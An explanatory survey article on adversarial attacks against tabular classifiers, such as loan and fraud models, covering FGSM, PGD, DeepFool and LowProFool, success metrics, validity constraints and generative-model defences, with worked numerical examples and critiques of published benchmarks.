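# Adversarial attacks on tabular classifiers and generative-model defences

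## Tabular records, adversarial examples and generative models

A tabular classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns one row of a table to a class. The row, or tabular record, might be a loan application, a card payment or a summary of a network connection, and the class is usually a yes or no answer, such as whether the applicant will default or the payment is fraudulent. An adversarial record is a row that someone has deliberately changed, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers first studied the problem on images, where tiny pixel changes can make a classifier err, and the work on tables is newer and more scattered. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) found 53 papers that propose such attacks, the earliest from 2018, spread over 46 venues.

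Some defences use a generative model, which learns the distribution of genuine records and can then score a record, rebuild it or produce new ones. They rely on the plausible assumption that genuine records fill only a small region of all possible rows (the data manifold) and that tampering tends to push a record out of it. But an attacker who knows about the generative model can look for changes that stay inside the region, so it matters a lot whether anyone tested the defence against such an attacker.

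### From a row to a vector

Neural networks operate on numbers, so each row must first become a list of numbers. Numerical fields are usually min-max scaled, $(v-\min)/(\max-\min)$, which puts every column between 0 and 1. An income of 42,000 in a column that runs from 0 to 200,000 becomes 0.21. Categories have no natural order, and numbering them 1, 2, 3 would impose one. One-hot coding instead gives each category its own input, with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 everywhere else. If the categories are single, married and divorced, "married" becomes [0, 1, 0].

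The vector can be much longer than the row. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) applies both steps to Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns above some threshold. Its 6 numerical and 8 categorical fields become 105 inputs, 99 of them from the categorical fields.

Most points in that 105-dimensional space do not correspond to a possible row. For example, no real record could have 0.4 under "married" and 0.6 under "divorced". Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, treat a one-hot field as invalid unless exactly one category is 1 and the others are 0.

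### The formal definition

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for the vector, $y$ for its true class and $\delta$ for the attacker's change. The definition that comes from image research has two conditions: the classifier errs, and the change is small. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, add a condition for tables:

$$f(x+\delta)\neq y,\qquad \text{cost}(\delta)\le\varepsilon,\qquad x+\delta\models T$$

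Here $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, $T$ is the set of validity constraints (the rules a real record must obey) and $\models$ means "satisfies".

Researchers normally measure the size of a perturbation $\delta$ with one of three distances. L0 is the number of entries that changed. L2 is the straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. L∞ is the largest single change, $\max_i|\delta_i|$. If one scaled field moves by 0.03 and another by 0.04, then L0 is 2, L2 is 0.05 and L∞ is 0.04.

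Changing a one-hot category from [0, 1, 0] to [1, 0, 0] gives an L2 distance of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, as does any other change of category. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that an attack algorithm's perturbation budget is then either so tight that categories rarely change or loose enough to let the numerical fields change a lot. Ben-Tov and colleagues instead cap the L∞ change of the ordered fields, after dividing each change by the range of its column, and separately keep the number of changed fields low. Their cap is 1/30 of the range, so a field that runs from 0 to 90 can change by at most 3.

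For an image, the validity condition is close to trivial. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) notes that clipping values back into their range is enough there. Tables need more, and Dyrmishi and colleagues sort the rules into three kinds:

- Mutability constraints cover the fields that an attacker can't change, such as date of birth or blood group.
- Structural constraints cover the type and range of each field. Age is a whole number from 0 to 120, and a yes/no field is 0 or 1.
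- Inter-feature constraints tie columns together, as when total debt has to equal mortgage debt plus credit-card debt.

Rules that tie columns together are harder to check, because each value can look fine alone. Ben-Tov and colleagues give the example of a web page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. Of the 53 attack papers, 33 enforce rules on mutability, 38 on structure and 28 on the relations between columns, but only 13 enforce all three. About three-quarters of the papers therefore leave at least one kind of rule unenforced, and some of the reported successes may be records that a basic data check would reject.

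An attack can also satisfy a constraint by accident. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) treats race and sex as immutable in COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records, and checks whether standard image attacks alter such fields. DeepFool did, but three other attacks did not, although nothing in their design protects immutable fields. The paper attributes this to the one-hot encoding.

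### One gradient step, and many

Training a classifier means lowering a loss $L$, a number that measures how badly the output misses the true class. An attacker can use the same quantity in reverse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each input, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every input by the full budget in its harmful direction:

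$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$$

A hypothetical lender's model approves an application when the score $3\cdot\text{income}-2\cdot\text{debt}+1\cdot\text{years employed}+0.1$ is above zero, with all fields scaled. An applicant with income 0.21, debt 0.60 and years employed 0.40 scores −0.07, and the model correctly rejects the application. With $\varepsilon=0.02$, FGSM raises income, lowers debt and raises years employed, each by 0.02. This increases the score by $0.02\times(3+2+1)=0.12$, to 0.05, so the model approves the application.

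Goodfellow and colleagues use this additive effect to explain why such attacks work. With $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $m$, the score of a linear model moves by $\varepsilon mn$, so many tiny changes add up to a big one. Random noise of the same size moves the score in both directions and cancels out on average. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, FGSM with $\varepsilon=0.25$ raised the error rate of a simple linear-type classifier to 99.9%. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, whereas one table in the benchmark by He and colleagues has five columns. If the linear explanation is right, an attacker on a narrow table has fewer small changes to add together and should need larger ones, other things being equal.

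Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point inside the budget, take a small step of size $\alpha$, and project the result back whenever it strays outside:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^t+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\right)$$

For an L∞ budget, the projection $\Pi$ clips each input to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. FGSM is roughly equivalent to taking a single step of size $\varepsilon$. He and colleagues use ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$.

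PGD became the standard test because of an experiment on how much the starting point matters. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of five images per set-up, and the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from digits and small photographs, whereas tabular data has rules that break up the smooth space in which PGD moves. In the lender example, 0.42 on a 40-year scale means 16.8 years of employment, but a form that takes only whole years forces the attacker back to 16. This attack still works after rounding, with a score of 0.03, but many others won't. TabPGD, the version by Ben-Tov and colleagues, therefore fits the step to each column's range, rounds whole-number fields, and switches a category when the gradients summed over the steps favour another one.

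### Why "invisible" doesn't carry over

In image research, the budget is justified because a person still sees the same picture if no pixel changes much, so the true class is unchanged and the new answer is an error. Tables offer no equivalent justification. In the lender example, 0.02 meant 4,000 of income and almost ten months of employment, and there is no reason to think that the two are equally easy to fake or that a clerk is equally likely to notice them. Some attacks, such as the early LowProFool, therefore weight the fields differently. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) accepts that inconspicuous changes matter wherever staff check cases by hand, but notes that nobody had compared the proposed measures of conspicuousness with one another or with human judgement.

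A small change to a record can also alter what it means. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one field differs, which is the smallest possible L0 change, but the lender's refusal is now probably correct. The formal definition would still count this as an error, because it compares $f(x+\delta)$ with the old label $y$. Only 6 of the 53 papers take this into account. A seventh, by Kireev and colleagues, acknowledges the issue but argues that it is irrelevant, because an adversary who gets what they wanted with a feasible record is a real threat even if the true label has changed.

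Much of this disagreement seems to depend on whether the change is a lie. If an unemployed applicant writes "employed", the original label is still correct and approval is a mistake. If the applicant really finds a job, approval may be right. The vector is identical in both cases, so benchmarks that work with vectors can't separate them, and their success rates rest on the unstated assumption that the applicant lied.

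### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, and either queries the model repeatedly and adjusts the record in response, or attacks a substitute model of their own and hopes that the result transfers. Some query attacks need the model's probabilities, while decision-based attacks, such as the one in *Boundary on the Table* (2025), need only the final label. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model, perhaps the architecture but not the weights. Dyrmishi and colleagues count 61 attacks in the 53 papers they review, of which 32 are black-box, 23 white-box and 6 grey-box. Black-box access is the realistic assumption for a fraudster facing a bank's server, while white-box tests give a better idea of the worst case.

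An attacker can know every weight of a classifier without knowing that a detector sits in front of it. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against classifier and defence together. Under the definition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker builds the attack only after the defender has completely specified the defence. This matters partly because of gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless without removing the classifier's errors. Plain PGD then fails and the classifier looks robust, although attackers have ways to recover usable gradients. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient".

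Even researchers who accept the need for adaptive attacks often test their defences too weakly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed all thirteen published defences they examined, although the researchers behind each had attempted adaptive tests. They concluded that such attacks cannot be automated because each needs tuning to the particular defence.

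There is little evidence on how well defences work for tabular data. Only 19 of the 53 attack papers report tests on any defended model, and 15 of those cover just one defence. The defence is nearly always adversarial training, which means training the classifier on adversarial records. Dyrmishi and colleagues include no generative model in their list of the main types of defence, but they left out papers that are mainly about defences. Most of the evidence on generative defences therefore has to come from the people who proposed them.

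### Four kinds of generative model

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder $e$ compresses a record into a short code, and the decoder $d$ rebuilds the record from it. Training minimises the reconstruction error, typically $\|x-d(e(x))\|^2$, over genuine records. The code is too short to hold a plain copy of the record, so the networks can only achieve a low error by learning regularities in the data, for instance that one column is the sum of two others. Given a record, the trained autoencoder produces a rebuilt version and a reconstruction error. A plain autoencoder isn't strictly a full generative model, because it has no distribution for drawing new codes.

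A variational autoencoder (VAE) supplies that distribution. Its encoder outputs a mean and a variance for a record's code, and its decoder reconstructs the record from a code drawn at random using those values. The training loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for codes that stray from a standard normal distribution. Decoding a code drawn from the standard normal distribution then produces a new record. The loss also bounds a given record's probability under the model, so it can be used as a score. According to *Diffusion and Flow Matching Models for Tabular Data* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the reconstruction error and the penalty can be hard to balance, and VAEs may struggle with columns whose values cluster around several peaks, which are common in tables.

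A generative adversarial network (GAN) sets two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a record, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a record is genuine:

$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb{E}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

A standard GAN generates new records, but it does not provide a probability or a latent code for an existing one. A defender who wants to repair a record therefore has to search for the noise input that produces the closest output. Li and colleagues list the usual problems as unstable training and mode collapse, where the generator covers only part of the data.

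A diffusion model adds noise to real records in many small steps until almost nothing of the original is left, and trains a network to undo those steps. The trained network can generate a new record from pure noise or clean up a real record that has a little noise on it. Gaussian noise suits numerical columns, while categorical columns need a discrete process. Li and colleagues describe diffusion models as generally more stable to train than GANs and less prone to mode collapse.

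A generative model that learns the distribution of a table doesn't necessarily produce valid records. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a finding that up to 99% of the records from tabular generative models broke feasibility constraints. This is a concern for anyone who plans to use such a model to judge whether a record is genuine.

### Putting the model to work as a defence

Defenders have used generative models in four ways:

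- To detect. The system flags any record whose reconstruction error $r(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. An adaptive attacker needs $f(x+\delta)\neq y$ and $r(x+\delta)\le\tau$ together.
- To repair. The system passes each record through the model $g$ before classifying it, which is purification. The attacker now needs $f(g(x+\delta))\neq y$.
- To supply parameters. The defender fits a probabilistic model such as a Bayesian network (a graph of which fields depend on which, with probabilities attached) and uses its numbers as starting weights for a neural classifier.
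- To supply training records. Synthetic rows enlarge the training set, often alongside adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues write as $\min_\theta\mathbb{E}[\max_\delta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)]$: pick the parameters $\theta$ that do best against the worst allowed change.

A fair test depends on how the defence uses its generative model. If the model supplied only weights or training rows, it is no longer involved when the classifier runs, so a strong white-box attack on the finished classifier already covers most of what an adaptive test requires. A detector or purifier still operates at run time, so an attack computed on the classifier alone ignores part of the system.

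### Counting successes

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered records that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that fool the classifier, although papers use different denominators to calculate it.

Suppose a classifier gets 860 of 1,000 test records right. An attack flips 430 of the 860, the other 140 stay wrong, and 258 of the 430 flipped records obey the validity constraints. Clean accuracy is 86% and robust accuracy is 43%. The attack success rate could be any of these:

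| What counts as a success, and out of what | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer, out of all test records | 570 / 1,000 | 57% |
| A flipped record, out of those first classified correctly | 430 / 860 | 50% |
| A flipped and valid record, out of those first classified correctly | 258 / 860 | 30% |
| A flipped record, out of those the attack returned | 430 / 430 | 100% |

The last row applies when an attack returns nothing on failure, as TabPGD does, and the evaluator counts only the records it returned. Ben-Tov and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the whole test set. But one of their networks had a clean accuracy of 86.1% on Adult, so under their formula an attack that changed nothing would score 13.9%. They also report a feasible success rate, which counts only wrong answers on records that satisfy the constraints. Dyrmishi and colleagues use the number of adversarial records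 generated as the denominator for both success rate and robust accuracy, so the two always sum to one, although they state that this holds only when the classifier got every original record right. Silva and colleagues use "attack success rate" only for targeted attacks, which aim at a particular wrong class, and "misclassification rate" for any change of prediction.

When a paper evaluates several attacks, reporting robust accuracy for each one separately can overstate robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends taking the best attack for each input and then averaging. If two attacks each break a different half of the records, robust accuracy is 50% under either attack alone but 0% when the best attack is taken for each record.

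## A loan application altered by LowProFool

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) consider a bank customer whose loan application a model is about to reject. The customer is willing to lie on the form, but an expert may read it too, so the altered application has to be approved by the model and look credible to the expert. Their attack, LowProFool (for "low profile"), tries to do both by making most of its changes in fields the expert is unlikely to check.

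### Small changes that add up

Suppose a lender uses logistic regression on five fields, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The model multiplies each field by a weight and adds the results to a constant, here 0.25, to get a score $z$. It converts the score into a probability of repayment, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and approves the loan if that probability is above 50%, which happens exactly when $z$ is positive. A hypothetical applicant looks like this:

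| Field | Value on the form | Scaled value | Weight | Contribution to $z$ | Gain from a helpful move of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60,000 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Debt | 50,000 | 0.50 | −2.5 | −1.25 | 0.05 |
| Years employed | 8 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Years at address | 10 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Monthly living costs | 1,200 | 0.30 | −2 | −0.60 | 0.04 |

With the constant added, the score is −0.15 and the probability of repayment is 46%, so the lender rejects the application. If every field moves by 0.02 in the helpful direction, the score rises by 0.20, to 0.05, the probability becomes 51% and the lender approves. On the form, this means 4,000 more income, 2,000 less debt, about ten more months in the job and at the address, and 80 a month less in living costs. No single change would have been enough, since even the income change adds only 0.06 to the score.

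Random errors of the same size rarely have this effect. If a clerk's errors shift each of the five fields by 0.02, up or down with equal chance, the 32 possible combinations change the score by zero on average. Only two of them raise it by more than 0.15. In one, every field moves in the direction that raises the score, and in the other, every field does except years at address, which has the smallest weight.

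The gap between aligned and random changes grows with the number of fields. With $n$ weights of equal size $m$, aligned changes move the score by $\varepsilon mn$, as in the linear explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues, while random ones typically move it by about $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. Aligned changes move the score about twice as far as random ones with five fields and ten times as far with a hundred.

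Real data shows the same contrast. In *TabAttackBench*, He and colleagues trained a logistic regression on BreastCancer, a medical dataset with 30 numerical columns. The model misclassified 6% of unaltered test records. Random noise with an average L2 size of 0.87 raised the error rate to only 11%. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, raised it to 98% with changes less than half that size.

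FGSM moves every field by the same amount, including fields that hardly affect the score. DeepFool, another attack from image research, looks for the shortest straight-line route to the boundary between the classes. For a linear model with weights $w$, that route is

$$\delta=-\frac{z}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

so each field moves in proportion to its weight. In the lender's model, income rises by 0.020 and years at address by only 0.007. The L2 size of the whole change is 0.032, compared with 0.045 for FGSM. On a neural network, DeepFool treats the boundary as straight near the current record, steps towards it, and repeats until the class changes.

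### One step over a split

A decision tree applies thresholds instead of adding up weights. Suppose another lender's tree rejects anyone with debt above 55,000, approves the rest if their income is at least 60,200, and otherwise approves only people employed for ten years or more. The same applicant earns 60,000 and has eight years of employment, so the tree rejects the application. If the applicant overstates their income by 200, which is 0.001 of the column's range, the tree approves it. The same change would raise the logistic model's score by only 0.003.

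The argument about random changes doesn't apply to the tree. A clerk who mistypes this applicant's income by 200 has an even chance of causing an approval, because income is the only field that matters and the split is very close to the applicant's value. An applicant who earns 50,000 would need a much bigger change to income, no matter how many small changes they made to other fields. Models that combine hundreds of trees are somewhere in between, because small steps over many splits can add up.

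Trees are also hard to attack with gradient methods such as FGSM or DeepFool. A tree's output is constant between splits, so the gradient there is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. An attacker can instead read the thresholds from a known tree or query an unknown one. Four of the five attacks in AURORA, the testing tool by Silva and colleagues, need only queries, so it can test CatBoost, a model built from trees.

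### Why some records are easy to flip

These examples involve three weaknesses. One is that a record can lie close to the model's decision boundary. In the benchmark by He and colleagues, DeepFool made a logistic regression misclassify every record in Higgs, a physics dataset, with an average L2 change of 0.014, but it needed 0.33 on house_16H, a financial dataset. The Higgs model was only 64% accurate before the attack, so many of its records probably lay close to the boundary. A lender could address this weakness by having a person review borderline applications.

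Small changes to many weak fields can also add up. Checking the most important field by hand wouldn't help much here, because no single field has changed enough to look odd.

The remaining weakness is a model's reliance on information that is easy to fake. A lender can check income against payslips and debt with a credit bureau, but may have to take the applicant's word for living costs. Even an applicant far from the boundary can cross it by lying heavily about such a field. LowProFool targets this weakness. Ballet and colleagues say that it exploits the difference between how much importance the classifier has learned to give each field and how much an expert would give it. In their illustration, the applicant leaves the salary alone and changes the number of pets.

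### The objective and the algorithm

LowProFool gives each field $j$ an importance $v_j>0$, meant to describe how likely an expert is to look into it. The perceptibility of a change $r$ is then its size after multiplying each entry by the importance of its field:

$$d_v(r)=\|r\odot v\|_p^2$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The ideal attack finds the change with the lowest $d_v$ that moves the record to the target class $t$ and keeps it within the set of coherent records. That problem is hard to solve directly, so Ballet and colleagues instead minimise

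$$g(r)=L(x+r,t)+\lambda\|v\odot r\|_p$$

The loss $L$ falls as the model comes to favour the target class, and the other term penalises changes to important fields. They use the L2 norm ($p=2$). The algorithm has these steps:

1. Start with no change, $r=0$.
2. Compute the gradient of $g$ and take a step of scale $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers it.
3. Add the accumulated change to the original record, and clip each field to the lowest and highest values in its column.
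4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, $N$.
5. Of all the versions that changed the model's decision, return the one with the lowest $d_v$.

If the setting $\lambda$ is too high, the attack avoids important fields so strictly that some records never reach the boundary. If it is too low, the attack behaves much like an ordinary one.

In the example of the hypothetical applicant, suppose the feature importances are 0.7 for income, 0.5 for debt, 0.4 for years employed, 0.3 for years at address and 0.1 for living costs.

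| Change | L2 size | Weighted size | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, all five fields by 0.02 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.05 |
| DeepFool, 2% past the boundary | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| Living costs alone, down by 0.08 | 0.080 | 0.008 | 0.01 |

Although understating living costs by 320 a month is the largest change by the ordinary measure, it is the smallest by the weighted one, so LowProFool would produce a similar change.

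### Results on four credit datasets

Ballet and colleagues calculated each field's importance from the data as its absolute Pearson correlation with the label (how closely the field and the outcome follow a straight-line relationship), then rescaled the values. They tested the attack on fully connected neural networks trained on four credit datasets, with 250 test records from each. They dropped categorical fields without a natural order, such as the purpose of a loan, and treated whole-number fields as continuous. The attacker had white-box access to the model and knew the whole dataset.

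The success rate is the share of all test records for which the model's decision changed. The sizes are averages over the successes only.

| Dataset | LowProFool success | DeepFool success | FGSM success | LowProFool L2 | DeepFool L2 | LowProFool weighted | DeepFool weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94.0% | 100% | 19.2% | 0.344 | 0.210 | 0.039 | 0.076 |
| Default Credit Card | 85.6% | 99.6% | 58.8% | 0.061 | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
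| Australian Credit | 96.8% | 100% | 0% | 0.710 | 0.500 | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94.4% | 99.6% | 0% | 0.124 | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0.024 |

LowProFool's changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's by the ordinary measure, but 20% to 60% smaller by the weighted one. LowProFool succeeded slightly less often than DeepFool. Ballet and colleagues explain that some records are far from the boundary and can reach it quickly only if important fields change, so the attack runs out of rounds. The averages leave out these failures, which makes LowProFool's changes look a little smaller than they would if both attacks were compared on the same records, especially on Default Credit Card, where LowProFool failed on 14% of records.

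The results support the narrow claim that an attacker can make much of a change in fields that correlate weakly with the label. They don't measure how often the attack gets a rejected applicant a loan, because the success rate also counts good applicants whom the attack caused to be rejected.

The poor results for FGSM are harder to believe. Ballet and colleagues conclude that the method works on images but fails on tables. A study by He and colleagues found that FGSM with a budget of 0.3 made between 84% and 100% of predictions wrong on five other tabular datasets, across all four models tested. Ballet and colleagues also report that the average FGSM change on German Credit had an L2 norm of 19.7. That dataset has 20 fields, so if they were scaled to run from 0 to 1, a change that stayed in range could be no larger than $\sqrt{20}$, about 4.5. The 2019 comparison probably ran FGSM with unsuitable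 settings and without the clipping that LowProFool used.

### Correlation in place of an expert

No loan officer took part in the experiments. The evidence that LowProFool's changes are hard to notice is their low weighted size, which is also what the attack minimises. DeepFool minimises the ordinary L2 size, and its changes are smaller by that measure. These results show that both optimisers work, but they don't show whether a person would spot either kind of change.

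Correlation is also a questionable guide to what an expert would check. Ballet and colleagues chose it for its simplicity and acknowledge that other definitions of importance are possible. Living costs, for example, may barely correlate with repayment across all applicants, because people who spend a lot tend to earn a lot. Among people with the same income, though, high costs make repayment harder, and a model can learn this. The field then has a large weight in the model but a low importance in LowProFool, which makes it an ideal target. But a loan officer might well compare an applicant's living costs with their income, and would then be checking a field that LowProFool changed because of its low importance score.

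Ballet and colleagues usefully compared the size of the changes with the distance from each original record to the nearest other record in the dataset. The weighted change was much smaller than this distance on three of the datasets, and only 5.9% of it on Default Credit Card. On Australian Credit, however, the change was almost four times this distance. The altered application was therefore much less like the original than another real applicant's was, so the change is hard to call imperceptible.

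Even a change that is small by every simple measure can produce an odd record. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* lists seven relevant properties: closeness to the original, the number of changed fields, fit with the overall distribution, caution in changing fields that vary little, preservation of fixed fields, permitted values, and relations between fields. LowProFool's objective covers a weighted form of closeness, and its clipping keeps values in range. It does not directly protect the other five, though its weights may do so indirectly. Later attacks explicitly enforce relations between fields.

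The Mahalanobis distance captures fit with the distribution better than a plain distance does. For a record $x'$, a data average $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds how much each field varies and how the fields vary together, it is

$$\text{MD}(x')=\sqrt{(x'-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x'-\mu)}$$

Suppose that income and living costs have a correlation of 0.9 and that an applicant is average on both. If the applicant lowers only living costs by one standard deviation, the Mahalanobis distance is 2.3. If both fields fall by one standard deviation, the Euclidean distance is 41% greater, but the Mahalanobis distance is only 1.0 because low earners usually have low living costs. An attack that hides its change in one unimportant field can therefore make the record as a whole more unusual.

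Using a distance as a cut-off has similar problems. AURORA gives a successful attack less credit if the altered record is too far from the original. The threshold is twice the number of categorical fields plus the sum of the absolute medians of the numerical ones. An attack gets full credit up to that distance and a tenth of the credit at twice that distance. This is meant to exclude implausible records, but changing one category adds exactly 2 to the distance, so under Silva and colleagues' formula an attack could change every category in a record, leave the numbers alone, and still get full credit.

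Changes that researchers call small can also be large. He and colleagues give an example of "minor yet realistic" changes to a German Credit record, in which the loan grows from 2,384 to 4,606 marks, its term increases from 24 to 31.3 months, and the applicant's age drops from 64 to 58.6. The model then predicts default instead of repayment. A lender would surely notice that the loan had almost doubled, and might agree that the new one was riskier.

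### Effectiveness and imperceptibility in TabAttackBench

*TabAttackBench* compares five white-box attacks with a random-noise baseline on eleven datasets and four types of model: logistic regression, a plain neural network, and two transformers designed for tables, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer. FGSM, PGD and BIM (which is PGD without the random start) limit how much any single input feature can change, while DeepFool and C&W search for a small L2 change. The benchmark does not include LowProFool, so it tests LowProFool's general aim but not the method itself.

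He et al. measured the L2 size of each change, the share of inputs changed, the share of altered records that were outliers by Mahalanobis distance, and the size of the changes relative to each column's standard deviation. Their success rate, like that of Ben-Tov et al., is a share of all test records, so it includes records the model misclassified without any attack. On the software dataset jm1, for example, C&W scores 19.25% against logistic regression with an average change of zero.

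Without an attack, for example, two of the 44 combinations of dataset and model had error rates of 20% (on Adult) and 14% (on house_16H).

| Attack | Adult, FT-Transformer: errors | L2 size | Outliers | house_16H, plain network: errors | L2 size | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 22% | 0.72 | 20% | 47% | 0.79 | 100% |
| FGSM | 90% | 0.64 | 97% | 100% | 1.01 | 100% |
| BIM | 92% | 0.63 | 98% | 100% | 0.94 | 100% |
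| PGD | 87% | 1.36 | 94% | 100% | 0.90 | 100% |
| C&W | 31% | 0.13 | 14% | 99.8% | 0.14 | 37% |
| DeepFool | 98% | 0.30 | 20% | 100% | 0.07 | 42% |

The three attacks with a cap on each input usually succeeded but produced records that were easy to tell from real ones. C&W made small changes but was unreliable. DeepFool had the best overall combination of success and resemblance to real records, although on Adult it failed more often against the other three models than against FT-Transformer. Its result against FT-Transformer is the most worrying for defences that look for unusual records, because 20% of the Adult records were outliers, barely more than the 16% or so among records that an attack left unchanged. In the preprint of the benchmark, He and colleagues suggest that attacks which preserve the data distribution in this way may be harder for distribution-based defences to detect.

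He and colleagues combine the four measures of imperceptibility into one score with a harmonic mean, where lower is better. A harmonic mean depends heavily on its smallest component, so one very good value can keep the score low even when another is very bad. For example, DeepFool succeeded on every jm1 record against TabTransformer with an average change of 0.065, and its score was well inside the range they call effective and imperceptible. But 81% of those altered records were outliers, compared with about 16% of unaltered ones.

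They also found that DeepFool's success rate tended to be higher where its changes were smaller (a correlation of −0.54), while the other four attacks showed the opposite pattern more weakly. They take this as evidence that the trade-off between success and subtlety isn't universal. A simpler explanation is that some models have decision boundaries close to most of their records, so attacks on them succeed more often and need smaller changes. An attacker who faces one particular model may still have to choose between a higher success rate and smaller changes.

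BIM became less successful against FT-Transformer as its budget grew, and its success rate on the dataset MiniBooNE fell from 100% to about 40%. A larger budget shouldn't weaken an attack, because it still allows every smaller change. The problem was tuning. When He and colleagues reduced the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20, the decline disappeared. Anyone who had run only the original version could have wrongly concluded that the model was robust.

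A more serious problem with the results on tables with categories is that the attacks can produce impossible rows. FGSM had a success rate of 99.97% against logistic regression on Adult, with an average L2 change of 1.96. Each input could change by at most 0.3, so a change of that size requires altering at least 43 inputs. Adult has only six numerical columns, so the attack must have put fractions into dozens of one-hot inputs, which no valid row can contain.

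The same arithmetic casts doubt on the finding that PGD was the only attack to alter categorical inputs consistently, changing about half of them on every model. He and colleagues attribute this to its projection step. But with a budget of 0.3, an attack can lower the active category only to 0.7 and raise another only to 0.3, so no category switches. BIM also keeps its changes within the budget, yet it did not change these inputs on the neural models. The more likely cause is PGD's random start, which adds noise to every input. Most one-hot inputs are 0, and clipping removes any negative noise from them, so about half stay changed.

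## Credit, fraud and security records attacked under validity rules

The impossible rows in the benchmark by He and colleagues had fractions in their category fields, which a simple check would catch. Other rows are impossible even though each field looks normal on its own, because some fields depend on others. An attacker who changes one field then has to change the fields that depend on it to match.

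### One change that forces two more

Suppose an applicant with a monthly income of 2,500 asks for an interest-free loan of 10,800 over 36 months. The lender's table holds the amount, the monthly instalment and the ratio of the instalment to income, and two rules connect them:

$$\text{instalment}=\frac{\text{amount}}{\text{term}},\qquad \text{ratio}=\frac{\text{instalment}}{\text{income}}$$

An attack now lowers the amount to 9,000.

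| Field | Original | Only the amount changed | Valid record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 10,800 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Instalment | 300 | 300 | 250 |
| Ratio | 12% | 12% | 10% |

Changing the amount alone breaks the instalment rule. Correcting the instalment to 250 then breaks the ratio rule, until the ratio falls to 10%.

Keeping the record valid uses some of the perturbation budget. If the three columns range from zero to 40,000, 1,250 and 50% respectively, changing the amount alone has an L2 size of 0.045, while the valid change to all three has a size of 0.072. The forced changes may also help the attacker, since a lower instalment probably raises the model's predicted probability of repayment.

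A real applicant fills in only the amount, and the lender's software calculates the other fields. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* that an attacker may not know these fields exist. In the system they describe, a monitor quarantines any record that breaks a rule and returns a rejection, whatever the model would have decided.

### Penalties, projections and repairs

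*Constrained Adaptive Attack*, a 2024 paper from the same group, writes rules as comparisons between arithmetic expressions, joined by "and" or "or". An expression can also refer to a field's original value, which covers rules such as "the attacker cannot reduce the number of connections". Each rule becomes a penalty that is zero when the record obeys it and grows as the record moves further from obeying it:

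| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a=b$ | $\lvert a-b\rvert$ |
| $a\le b$ | $\max(0,\,a-b)$ |
| Rule 1 and rule 2 | The sum of their penalties |
| Rule 1 or rule 2 | The smaller of their penalties |

In the paper's credit data, for example, a loan must run for 36 or 60 months, and an applicant can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. A record with a term of 40 months, 12 open accounts and 10 accounts in total gets a penalty of $\min(4,20)+2=6$. The attack then climbs the gradient of a combined loss, which rewards fooling the classifier $h$ and subtracts the penalty for every rule $\omega_i$:

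$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\ell(h(x),y)-\sum_i \text{penalty}(x,\omega_i)$$

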